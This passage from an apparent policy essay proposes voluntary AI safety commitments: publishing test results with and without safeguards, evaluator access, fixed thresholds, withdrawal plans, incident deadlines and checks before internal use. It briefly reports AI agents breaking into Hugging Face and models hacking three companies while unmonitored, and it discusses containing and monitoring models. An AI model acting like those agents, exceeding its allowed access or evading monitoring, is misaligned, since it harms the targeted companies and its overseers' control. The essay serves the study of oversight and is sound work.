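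| Fix thresholds in advance | Yes, if published | Yes, but rivals may gain | For severe risks | Partly |
| Test the product as sold | Yes, by buying it | Only with the deployer's help | Yes | Mostly |
| Report an interpretability audit | Only with access to the model | Yes | For leading models | Yes, without a pass mark |
| Release in stages, with stated grounds for withdrawal | Yes | Yes, unless it publishes the weights | Yes | Yes |
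| Monitor use and report incidents by a deadline | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check models before internal use | Hardly, without insiders | Yes | For the strongest models | Partly |

### Results, evaluators and thresholds

A test without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by breaking them, and a test with safeguards shows how hard they are to break. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies published only one kind. They used models that are now old to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally risky. (The researchers had no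 access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.)

Developers already run many of these tests, so publishing both sets of results would take little extra work. For the most dangerous abilities, they could publish only whether the model passed a threshold. They should also describe their methods, because there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

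A developer could promise to give external evaluators 20 business days with every major new model, as set out in the code of practice. This is longer than most recent test periods. The period would start when the evaluators received a nearly final version, and they would get a few more days if the developer changed it much afterwards. The developer should also give up the right to block publication, except to protect confidential or dangerous details. Anthropic has accepted similar terms for reviews of its risk reports, under which a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

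Some people want developers to go further and accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company throughout training, much as American bank examiners do at the largest banks. An embedded evaluator could see the failed tests and near misses that never reach a system card. METR and Redwood Research had similar access at OpenAI for six days, but only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to think like them. To reduce that risk, evaluators could rotate between companies, and someone other than the developer could pay them.

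Fixed thresholds are hard to promise because it can be unclear whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

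Anthropic has also redefined a threshold after setting it. The threshold concerns AI automating AI research, and one sign of this is a doubling of the rate of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the revised definition, the threshold is not crossed if the overall rate of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. There may be good reasons for the change, but a commitment is weak if the developer can redefine the limit as it approaches it.

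A better commitment would specify the test, the threshold score and the resulting action before training starts. It would also require the developer to apply the stricter safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have already applied stricter safeguards for this reason in some cases. The developer could still change the threshold for later models, but not for a model already in training.

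### The product, the audit and the launch

The developer or deployer that sells the finished product could promise to run tests at least as long as the longest 10% of real sessions. If one user in ten talks for more than 50 minutes, a ten-minute test misses the later part of those conversations, when safeguards are most likely to weaken. If children will use the product, the company could add a small supervised trial with families. For harms that build up over months, it could promise to start a longer study and publish the results by a fixed date.

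Developers should report interpretability audits but not treat a clean result as sufficient grounds for release, because it proves little. A useful report would name the tools, state how often they detected faults that colleagues had deliberately planted in similar models, and describe what the tools detected in the new model.

A staged release needs a written plan for reversing it. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explores such plans for cases where checks before release fall short. A plan should name the result that would trigger a withdrawal, the person who decides, the deadline, and what users will get instead. For example, a developer could promise to restore the previous version within 24 hours if the new one endorses self-harm in more than one in 10,000 relevant test conversations. Developers of open-weight models have to apply the same criteria before publication, when deciding whether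 to release the weights.

Monitoring promises should cover the harms that the law leaves out. A developer could promise to tell deployers about a serious fault within two working days and the public within two weeks, both counted from when its staff first learned of it. It should publish how many conversations it checked and how long each correction took, rather than promise a low number of incidents, because the easiest way to report fewer incidents is to stop looking for them.

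### Checks before a developer uses its own model

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outside testing to start during training. In July 2026 he wrote, as Axios reported, that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Long before release, developers give new models tools, code and computers to work on. A model that can break into other systems can do so from those computers.

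That summer's break-ins support him. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off the models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

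Hobbhahn's argument is much weaker for consumer products such as talking toys, which cause harm after release. Developers need both checks because each addresses a different danger.

Developers also can't check a model internally without running it, so the first tests should take place on computers with no route to the internet, and the model should get tools and wider access only as it passes. The developer would switch on its monitors before the first run and tell an outside evaluator when staff began using the model for real work. These precautions rely partly on unsolved science. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it's hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

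OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of a leading model. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use, but admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous.

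Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. Staff could therefore be using such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company knows about it.

### A one-page commitment for a homework assistant

Suppose a small company builds a homework assistant on a large developer's model and sells it to schools for pupils aged 11 to 16. A school could ask for a one-page document signed by both companies.

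The developer promises to:

1. publish the model's results on self-harm and sexual content when it releases the model, with and without safeguards, and state how long each external evaluator had
2. give the deployer 30 days' notice of any change to the model except an urgent safety repair, and keep the old version available for another 60
3. warn the deployer within two working days of learning about a fault that could harm children
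4. respond within one working day when the deployer reports such a fault, and offer an earlier version if it can't correct the fault within a week.

The deployer promises to:

1. test the finished assistant before launch and after every change of model, in 3,000 simulated conversations and 60 hour-long ones with adults playing pupils
2. delay the launch if any of these conversations contains sexual content or encourages self-harm, or if the assistant writes the whole assignment in more than 5% of the cases where a pupil asks it to
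3. start with 500 pupils for one 12-week term, with their parents' consent, and compare their sleep and their marks in supervised exams with those of similar classes
4. have a trained person read every serious complaint within one school day and tell the school
5. switch the assistant off within 24 hours if it encourages a pupil to self-harm, and keep it off until it passes the tests again
6. publish the number of pupils, conversations and serious complaints every term, and the time each correction took.

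The division follows what each company can see and change.

Testing before launch is not enough. If all 3,000 simulated conversations are clean, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar conversations would go wrong. If 500 pupils each have four conversations a week, they will have 24,000 in the first term, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 24 bad ones. This is why the page also covers complaints and withdrawal. If the company has a reliable way of noticing bad conversations and finds none in the first term, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about one in 8,000.

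The page doesn't guarantee that the assistant is safe or will improve anyone's marks. A single term is also too short to show whether pupils who use the assistant for five years end up writing worse essays. A school could renew the agreement each year only if the comparison with other classes continues.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a careful company may lose to a careless one. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument against promising to stop for an unknown period, but a poor one against publishing test results, which takes a few days of staff time. Developers could make the more demanding promises conditional, as Anthropic has done, but someone outside the company should decide whether the conditions apply.

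Another complaint is that voluntary promises are unenforceable, since a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. California's law partly changes this, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. That is a small fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million in under half an hour. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document that binds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a separate document for legal compliance, and Calvin complains that Anthropic's contains no binding provisions on internal use.

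Contracts may work better for consumer products. A school could make the homework page part of its agreement with the deployer, which would need matching terms from the developer. If the assistant changed without notice, the school could stop paying. A parent buying a toy lacks that bargaining power, so a shop would have to demand the terms on its customers' behalf. Companies could also protect employees who report broken promises. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and plans to commission an outside review of its main procedures about once a year.

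Whether a small company can afford all this depends on what it does. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggests that containing autonomous models may now take substantial computing resources. But a company that sells a homework assistant doesn't train such models, so its main cost is testing. At $30 an hour for the adults and 50 cents for each simulated conversation, one round of the tests above would cost $3,300. If the developer changed its model six times a year, repeating the tests each time would cost the deployer almost $20,000 a year.

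Testing the product every time the model changes could cost too much for a company with three employees. Developers could reduce the cost by changing the model less often, and schools could share a set of tests. But a company that can't afford to test how its product talks to children shouldn't sell it to schools.

### What each of the four views could accept

People who want to wait for adequate tests could accept all eight commitments, but would consider most of them too weak unless a bad result stopped the release. They would care most about fixed thresholds and enough time for external evaluators, and would want governments to enforce both. Those who want the whole field to slow down would add checks before internal use.

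Supporters of gradual release could readily accept staged access, monitoring, deadlines for incident reports and stated grounds for withdrawal. A 20-day test before every minor update would defeat the purpose of releasing gradually, but they could accept one before a large jump in ability, when experience with the previous model is a poor guide. OpenAI itself has supported checks during training since the summer of 2026.

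People who prefer testing products to testing models would start with the product as sold, and would want incident reports to include how much people used it. They might see little value in an interpretability audit of a model inside a homework assistant, but they would still need thresholds for rare, catastrophic misuse.

People who hope to speed up safety research would value published results and better access for evaluators, because researchers could learn from both. They would also want audits to report how often the tools fail, to show what needs work. Their main worry about fixed test periods is that automation may soon make 20 days unnecessary for some tests, so they would rather developers commit to the work evaluators must complete than to a number of days.

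At least four of the commitments don't require agreement about how dangerous future models will be, so everyone could accept them: publishing results with and without safeguards, testing the product as sold, setting grounds for withdrawal in advance, and reporting incidents by a deadline. The serious disagreement is over who can stop a release, and for how long, when the evidence is unclear.
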